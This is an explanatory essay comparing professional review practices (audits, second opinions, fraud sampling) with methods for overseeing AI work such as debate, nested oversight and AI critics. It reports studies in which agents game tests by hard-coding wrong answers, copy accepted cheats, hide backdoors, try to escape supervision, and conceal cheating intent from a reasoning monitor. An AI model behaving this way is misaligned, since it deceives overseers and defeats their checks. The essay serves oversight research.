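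A judge can use these criteria to exclude a method that few competent scientists would accept, without deciding who is right. But two actuaries could use the same accepted method and still disagree about whether to expect 22 or 25 years of payments, and the jury would then have to choose between them. General acceptance and peer review also depend on what other experts think, so a mistake that a whole field shares could pass both.

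Doctors often ask a colleague for a second opinion. How much that helps depends on how the colleague reaches it. Goldman shows this with a calculation that applies to any two experts, A and B, who agree on a claim:

odds that the claim is true = prior odds × (P(A agrees if true) ÷ P(A agrees if false)) × (P(B agrees with A if true) ÷ P(B agrees with A if false))

Suppose half of the patients with a certain shadow on a scan have cancer. A radiologist reports cancer in 80% of the patients who have it and in 20% of those who do not. After one report of cancer, the odds are 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The effect of a second report of cancer varies a great deal:

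| How the second radiologist works | Chance of cancer if both report it |
|---|---|
| Reads the scan without seeing the first report, equally accurately and with independent errors | 94% |
| Sees the first report and agrees with 90% of correct cancer reports and 60% of wrong ones | 86% |
| Sees the first report and agrees with 90% of cancer reports, right or wrong | 80% |

In the last row, the second radiologist sometimes disagrees, but the second opinion adds nothing because they are just as likely to agree when the first radiologist is wrong as when the first is right. A second radiologist who has seen the first report can still add useful evidence by looking hard for reasons to reject it. Hiding the first report is a simpler safeguard, but two radiologists with the same training may still make the same mistake.

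In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be informative, for example, if the follower had chosen carefully which expert to follow. A colleague who was handed the first radiologist's report made no such choice, so this example gives little reason to treat their agreement as informative.

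### How a novice can choose between experts

When two experts disagree, Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

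Goldman is cautious about most of these. A skilled debater can sound better informed than an expert, which is also a concern for proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs.

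Track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place at the time can see whether it happens.

The actuary's assumption about life expectancy becomes easier to check in the same way. Suppose the plan has 2,000 pensioners and the actuary's table predicts 50 deaths a year. Chance alone will usually produce between about 36 and 64, so an auditor would notice only a large mistake from one year's deaths. Over five years the table predicts 250 deaths, and the usual range narrows to within about 13% of that. An auditor can count deaths without knowing how anyone built the table, but needs several years of them to find a smaller mistake.

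Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a novice needs expertise to apply these tests properly. For instance, scientists constantly rely on one another, and an outsider can't easily tell when they do so too much. A novice who asks other experts to rate the two rivals must then decide which raters to trust. Both sides of a public dispute can accuse each other of bias and disagree about whose past predictions came true. Even a mechanic's record is only partly visible, because the driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

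Levy accepts that people use these tests and can gain knowledge through them. But he thinks the tests mostly extend trust from people and institutions we already trust to new ones, so they help only those who already trust the right sources.

This objection is strong in disputes such as the one over climate change, where organized opponents can produce their own credentials and fluent arguments. It is weaker in an audit, because comparing a discount rate with bond yields takes very little trust in actuaries. But Levy describes the auditor's use of credentials well. An auditor who trusts the actuarial profession can use its qualifications to choose an actuary, but not to check whether the profession as a whole is right about how long people will live.

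### What these reviews depend on

All of these practices become much harder without other competent specialists, such as another actuary to question the life-expectancy table or another radiologist to read the scan. Some auditors already work without that help. The SEC notice includes figures for audits inspected by the PCAOB in 2017 in which the audit firm relied on a company specialist's work. Larger US firms used no specialist of their own in 26 of 162 such audits (16%), and smaller US firms used none in 28 of 45 (62%). As with the PCAOB's other inspection figures, the shares across all audits may differ.

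Credentials let the auditor rely on other specialists' judgment without hiring them for every job. But they are evidence of general competence, and a well-qualified actuary can still choose the wrong mortality table for foundry workers. Independent evidence, such as payment records, bond yields and death records, can expose an error that every actuary involved has missed. It is also the easiest of these safeguards to keep if an AI system does the actuary's calculation.

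Personal liability gives people a reason to use the other safeguards. An actuary who biases an estimate risks their career, and an auditor who files the actuary's report without reading it risks punishment. The SEC and the PCAOB have both brought cases against auditors over their use of specialists, and a 2017 SEC case named an individual accountant as well as KPMG. Auditors who face liability still lack actuarial expertise, but they have more reason to consult another actuary. With an AI system, only the people who build it or use its work can face this pressure.

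## Reviewing AI work beyond human expertise

An auditor can compare an actuary's discount rate with bond yields without knowing actuarial science. A reviewer can check some AI answers in full just as easily, even if they were hard to find. For example, factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

RSA, a common kind of encryption, is secure only because very large numbers are hard to factor, and cryptographers publish challenge numbers to find out how hard. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor one with 896 bits, or about 270 digits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). A reviewer can check the answer by multiplying the two factors on a laptop, which takes a fraction of a second. This check catches practically every wrong answer, and the reviewer doesn't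 need to understand the method or trust Weis.

Multiplication checks only the factors, though. Weis also said that many organizations with large fleets of data-center chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Reviewing that claim does take expertise, because someone has to estimate the resources the larger computation would need.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Anthropic has published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely on its own. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can read that statement in a minute and use Lean to check the proof.

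People still have to check whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a company asks an AI system to write a sorting program and prove that it works, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so Lean would correctly accept the proof even though the program is useless. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

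Research results can be harder to check in this way because their statements rest on more definitions. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved how many operations are needed for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in much audio and imaging software. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) reports that, in the standard linear-circuit model, transforming a signal of n points takes about n × √(log n) operations and cannot be done in fewer. The proof passed Lean's check, but a reviewer still has to confirm that the Lean definition of a circuit is the standard one and that it counts operations in the usual way.

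Someone who wants faster software also needs to know the constant factors, which the bounds leave out. For a million points, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so ignoring constant factors, the familiar method takes roughly 20 million operations and the new one roughly 4.5 million. If the new method's constant factor were ten times that of the familiar method, it would need about 45 million operations and would be slower at this size.

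Audit reviewers have to judge whether the results support the conclusions, but the proof checker Lean does nearly all of that for a proof. The reviewer still has to judge whether the proof achieves its objective, and should also check which assumptions it relies on, since a proof can assume the thing that was in doubt.

Nobody knows how to write "this contract protects the client" as a formal statement, and the same is true of most professional work. Researchers have tried to help people review such work better by giving them AI assistance.

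### Sandwiching

Testing that help is awkward. If nobody can judge the answers, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Sandwiching avoids the problem by using tasks that are too hard for the supervisors in the experiment but not for everyone. The researchers:

1. choose a task that experts do well and that non-experts and the AI model do badly on their own
2. ask non-experts to do it with the model's help but without any help from experts
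3. score the results against the experts' answers

In the founding experiment, published in 2022, Bowman and colleagues used two sets of questions: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages that participants had too little time to read properly. The participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. Copying the assistant's answers would only have matched its score, so the participants must have corrected some of its mistakes.

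This hypothetical example shows how to calculate a catch rate from such a result. Suppose the assistant gets 60 of 100 questions right, experts get 90, and participants using the assistant get 75. If the participants kept 57 of the assistant's right answers and corrected 18 of its 40 wrong ones, they caught 45% of its errors and changed three right answers to wrong ones, neither of which can be calculated from the total score alone.

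Laboratories that slip known abnormal slides into a screener's work do something similar. They also have an answer key, which they can always make because some pathologist can read the slides. There is no key for AI work that no expert can judge, so supervisors have to assume that a method that worked on easier tasks will keep working. The assistant in the 2022 experiment was unreliable, but nobody had set it up to mislead people, so the result is weak evidence about one that does mislead them.

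### Asking an AI system for criticism

A second model, or another copy of the one that produced the work, can also read it and list specific mistakes. A person then checks each alleged mistake and decides whether to accept the work. This can help because confirming a mistake is often much easier than finding it. In the Ayinde case, once the council's lawyer had questioned the five judgments, anyone could have looked them all up in under half an hour.

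*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained models to critique computer code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also invented bugs, but a person working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

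Invented faults are a serious problem because a critic can catch more real faults just by objecting more often. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with expert judgments. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, identified 5.4% of the unsound proposals and wrongly rejected none of the sound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it identified to 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

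Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are unsound:

| Prompt | Unsound proposals flagged | Sound proposals flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Aggressive | 56 | 230 | 20% |

Someone would have to examine 286 flagged proposals to find 56 bad ones. That may be worth doing if each check takes five minutes, but not if each takes a week. The aggressive prompt may have only lowered the model's threshold for flagging a proposal, without making it better at telling good proposals from bad ones. Newer models may catch more bad proposals and flag fewer good ones, but a supervisor choosing a critic should still ask for both figures.

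Criticism from an AI system resembles an audit manager's review notes, but the reader may know less than the critic. An auditor who reads "this life-expectancy table is for office workers" can check whether the company's employees work in a foundry instead. The same auditor can do little with a note that the actuary has mishandled the correlation between two variables. An empty list of faults is even harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on the critic's catch rate. With the standard prompt above, an empty list would mean almost nothing.

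### Debate before a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater sees the other's arguments and can reply. The judge may not know enough to find a mistake in an argument, but the opposing debater does and has a reason to point it out. The method works if it is easier to expose a lie than to tell a convincing one.

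Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, each claimed it showed a different digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them.

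Later experiments used language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the debaters could read. People answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI judges were correct 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one.

A judge who can't read the story, though, lacks information rather than skill. A debater can supply the missing information by quoting the sentence that settles the question. With a difficult proof or a medical diagnosis, the judge may see all the evidence and still not understand it.

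In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the result of a debate between two AI models depends on the judge. They ran three-round debates, varying which models argued and which judged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no more likely to persuade the judge. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, BoolQ, more capable models were hardly better judges.

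That is encouraging for supervisors who can improve the judge. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue regardless of whether they are true.

A debater can also hide a mistake in an argument so long that the opponent, who knows the conclusion is wrong, cannot find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a partial solution in theory. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it does not have to locate the flaw. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win without doing far more work than a dishonest one. It is not yet known whether real tasks meet those assumptions.

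AI debate resembles a trial in which each side calls its own expert. But opposing lawyers can gather separate evidence and hire experts from different backgrounds, whereas two copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to miss the same things. US judges also exclude testimony based on unsound methods before a jury hears it. In the usual form of AI debate, nobody screens the debaters' arguments before the judge sees them.

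### Supervising stronger systems in steps

If the gap between a person and an AI system is too wide for any of this to work, the person could try to cross it in steps. A trusted weak system supervises a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger system becomes trusted and supervises the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and tried to estimate its probability of success.

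The first experiments were four games between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to escape supervision. Language models played both roles.

| Game | What Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates villagers while posing as one | Discusses with other villagers and votes out a suspect | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges the debate | 51.7% |
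| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to stop it | 9.4% |

The last column is for a target system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess. In a chess-like contest, if the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, then

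P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, based on its results against the others. The researchers compared these with a rough measure of its general ability, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once there is nothing left to learn.

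How much each side gained from general ability varied widely between games. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the Guards improved faster. In Wargames, only the Guards improved. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained much more than Guards did, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors fooled the Guard no more often than weaker models' did, so the result is less worrying than it sounds.

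For nested oversight, the researchers split the total gap into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the Guard's chances of winning each one. More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. Suppose the Guard's job is easier, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. The formula then gives:

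| Steps | Chance of success, 400-point gap | Chance of success, 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% |

With a 400-point gap, two steps are best and succeed 58% of the time. With an 800-point gap, four are best, but they succeed only 33% of the time. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap would lower the chance of success. Across 400 points, it would fall from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

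In the four real games, success generally fell as the gap grew. Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, though it is much higher than the figures for the other games. As the gap widens, the estimate for debate settles near 50%.

These numbers are not forecasts. The researchers told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The models are also old now. I would be wary of reading much into the difference between 9.4% and 13.5%, for instance.

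The argument that risks multiply is harder to dismiss. Engels and colleagues extend it to supervision that must succeed repeatedly because one failure means losing control for good. If each new generation of AI carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of getting through seven generations without one is less than half.

An extra tier of review adds protection in an audit because the lead auditor could read any of the files directly. Nested oversight has a similar tiered structure, but the person at the start of the chain can't understand the work at the end, and each extra step adds another point where oversight can fail.

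A supervisor could borrow from auditing by testing the systems at every level on problems with known answers, including some that are hard to solve but easy to check. If the strongest system fails these, the supervisor learns of it directly, without relying on reports from the systems in between.

### How well AI judges research

All these methods rely on an AI system's judgment at some point, so it matters how good that judgment is when no test can settle the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers.

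Most of the work went into getting reliable labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion. After it, agreement was 68% for judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

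The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even this result was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, where two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly below 50% is probably bad luck rather than reliably bad taste. But the newer models showed no improvement on this test, though they had improved a great deal on other benchmarks.

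Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when two proposals address the same question because the models then give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it. This is a problem because a proposal can answer the question well and still be a poor use of six months.

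There are reasons to be cautious about the gap between 60% and 77%. The test includes only pairs on which a researcher was confident, which probably favors people. The labels are also the experts' opinions, so a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Carrying out a few of the proposals to see which ones work would address some of these concerns, but it would take months.

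Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In work by Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in other models, and their best methods beat experienced researchers' ideas on the chosen benchmarks. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests experiment design, the best model beat the expert baseline. A supervisor could reasonably let AI run and compare a hundred experiments but have people decide which question is worth testing.

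The research group Epoch AI found another weakness when it tested models on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

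A model's preference for its own writing is a problem for any company that uses the same model to write and to review. If the model compares its draft with an employee's improved version, it may restore the weaker draft. Hiding who wrote each version might not help, since the model may still rate its own style higher. A company can measure the bias cheaply by collecting 50 pairs in which experts agree that the human version is better, then counting how often the model picks its own.

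### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that adding more agents to check one another often failed to make up for a weak reviewer. They compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that costs

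(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one of the two goals, and teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore poor evidence of how a team will perform.

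Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer worked on one module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it if they found out. On average across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference was 4 points. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well. Another Claude model identified these behaviors from the transcripts, so its errors could also have affected the result.

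The researchers had programmers review one another, dedicated reviewers approve each module, or the manager approve everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring programmers to escalate safety concerns to the manager did not reliably work either, because an agent that never runs the whole program has no concerns to escalate.

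Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across models, compared with the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, the gain rose to 32 points. Using both was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

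The measure rewards caution, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score but be unreasonably expensive. The researchers therefore aimed to match a single agent's choices rather than get the highest score. They also tested only Claude models.

Hospitals and audit firms have long used the same arrangement, with one attending for each patient and one engagement partner for each audit. The safety lead is more like the engagement partner than the uninvolved partner who approves the report, because the lead can fix problems directly. But an engagement partner usually has years more experience than the staff, while the safety lead is the same model as its colleagues, so it can misunderstand sepsis in the same way they do.

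A supervisor without medical training can make up for some of that by holding back the records of some patients whose diagnoses are known, running the finished program on them, and counting how many patients with sepsis it would send home.

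## Concealed errors, shared errors and missing penalties

A supervisor who holds back patient records for testing also has to keep the agents from seeing them. An agent that can read them may write a program that passes the test but fails on other patients, and the supervisor will see only the good score. Graded review assumes that workers do not plan their errors around the reviewer, that a second reviewer will notice much of what the first one missed, and that workers have something to lose if they cut corners. These assumptions are safer for most professionals than for AI systems.

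### How auditors look for fraud

An honest mistake and a fraud can leave the same wrong number in a company's accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* distinguishes them by intent, which matters to auditors because people who commit fraud usually hide what they did. They may forge signatures, alter shipping documents or get a customer to confirm a false sale. Auditors are not experts in authenticating documents, and the PCAOB warns that procedures that are effective for finding errors may not detect fraud.

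Auditors must stay alert to fraud whatever their past experience of the company, whereas under entrustment a good record earns lighter review. A bookkeeper with ten clean years probably makes few mistakes, but one who hid thefts well would have an equally clean record.

The board that writes international auditing standards has revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, partly to reinforce this skepticism (IAASB, 2025). The new version applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. According to Ciferi, an unofficial guide, the old version let auditors recognize their past experience of managers' honesty, and the new one drops that wording.

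Managers who can override the company's controls need special attention because they might post a false sale on the last night of the year, after the routine checks have run. Auditors therefore examine journal entries and other late adjustments directly. The closest equivalent in AI work is an agent that can edit its own tests or logs.

Auditors also have to make some of their procedures unpredictable, according to the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*. They might arrive unannounced to count the stock in a warehouse, open some boxes, and check that the stacks are not hollow.

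### Why a known sampling rule fails

Suppose a clerk makes 1,000 payments a month and a manager checks 100 of them. Five of the payments are wrong, either because the clerk made honest mistakes or because the clerk is stealing. The manager's chance of selecting at least one of the five depends on how the manager chooses:

| How the manager chooses | Five honest mistakes | Five thefts |
|---|---|---|
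| Every tenth payment, as the clerk knows | 41% | 0% |
| 100 at random, after the clerk has made the payments | 41% | 41% |

The known rule catches honest mistakes as well as random selection does, because such mistakes are as likely to fall on a tenth payment as on any other. A manager who had tested the rule only on honest mistakes would have no reason to change it. The clerk could also defeat a rule that covers every payment over $10,000 by splitting a theft of $45,000 into five payments of $9,000.

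Random selection still leaves the nonsampling risk that the manager will look at a forged invoice and believe it. A phone call to the supplier would probably expose the forgery, unless the supplier took part in the fraud.

### AI agents that write code to pass the test

Programmers often let a coding agent run the tests that will decide whether its work is acceptable, so the agent has access to exactly what the tests cover. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how reward hacking spreads between agents.

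Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, as if it required 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could write code that gave the wrong answer for that one input, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

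| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such message cheated.

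The AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, so its catch rate was above 99%. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Under the errors-left formula, this reviewer would seem nearly perfect, because the formula treats the number of errors as fixed before review begins. In a team that shares its work, others can still learn how to cheat from a rejected cheat. Removing it from the record might help, but Vaid did not test that.

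Late corrections only partly worked. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record showed no verdict on it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which serve the same purpose as an auditor's unannounced visit.

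Starting a new session may also reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

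Every task was a programming problem that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

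These agents' cheating was also visible to anyone who read the code, but training can make cheating harder to see. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating from a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. A developer who penalizes all the cheating a monitor finds may therefore train agents to cheat in ways it can't detect.

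### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer is a common answer to a low catch rate. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between those extremes, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

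m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 |

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured this by planting errors in astrophysics papers and recording which ones six AI reviewing systems found. The correlation between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. At those correlations, two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss between 72 and 126 of 1,000. A second reviewer is still worth having, but it leaves two to three times as many errors as it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

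The best models may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.64% of them. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%.

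Correlation also limits what a bigger panel can do. A panel of n equally correlated judges is worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than about 2.6.

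All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong about 9% of the time. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement looks convincing even when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap in errors was greater among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored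 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong at once. The human figures also come from a different study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

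### Choosing an independent reviewer

Auditing has strict rules about who may review whom. The SEC's test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) considers whether a relationship gives accountants a conflicting interest or has them audit their own work, act as the client's management or advocate for the client. Familiarity can also be a problem. According to PwC's *Question 1* (2003), the lead partner and the partner who does the second review must leave an audit after at most five years and stay away for another five. *Revisions to the Code Addressing the Objectivity of an Engagement Quality Reviewer*, from an ethics code for accountants, suggests having another firm redo part of the work as a safeguard.

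These rules mainly protect the reviewer's willingness to object. They do less about errors that come from shared training. Similarly, having one vendor's model review another's work may remove the reviewer's bias toward its own output, but their errors may not be independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between three Google models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding the small models to a panel made it more independent, but not always more accurate. On one set of questions, the three leading models alone got 93.3% right by majority vote, and a mixed panel of 11 got 91.5%. On another set, the leading models got 68.0% and the mixed panel got 71.3%.

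Using a different model to find mistakes in a document looks promising, but the evidence is not settled. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. The study is small, and Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

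A supervisor can often make a second check more independent by using a different kind of evidence. If a model summarizes a contract from a blurred scan and misreads a figure, a second model reading the same scan may make the same mistake. A clerk who compares the figure with the bank's payment record is much more likely to notice the error.

### What a professional has to lose

Professionals can work under light review partly because a single discovered lapse can be so expensive. A lawyer may lose a license, a doctor may face a lawsuit, and an audit firm may lose clients who had nothing to do with the failed audit. The basic economics of deterrence compares what a worker gains by cutting a corner, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a reviewer checks a share c of the work and has a catch rate of s, cutting the corner does not pay when

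c × s × F > G

Suppose an associate could save $400 worth of time by not looking up the cases in a brief, and the reviewer's catch rate is 70%.

| Share of briefs checked | Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | about $570 |
| 10% | 7% | about $5,700 |
| 1% | 0.7% | about $57,000 |

A partner can therefore check a tenth as often if the penalty is ten times as large. An associate who stood to lose a license worth $1 million in future earnings would have reason to look up the cases even if the partner checked only one brief in a thousand.

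The trade-off has limits. A $57,000 fine is no worse than a $5,000 one for someone who has only $5,000. People may also misjudge small risks, and a harsh penalty can make a worker hide a mistake when the supervisor most needs to hear about it. Above all, penalties work by affecting choices, so they do little about errors the worker doesn't know about. False citations kept appearing in English courts after the High Court's well-publicized warning, perhaps partly because some lawyers still didn't realize that their tools could invent cases.

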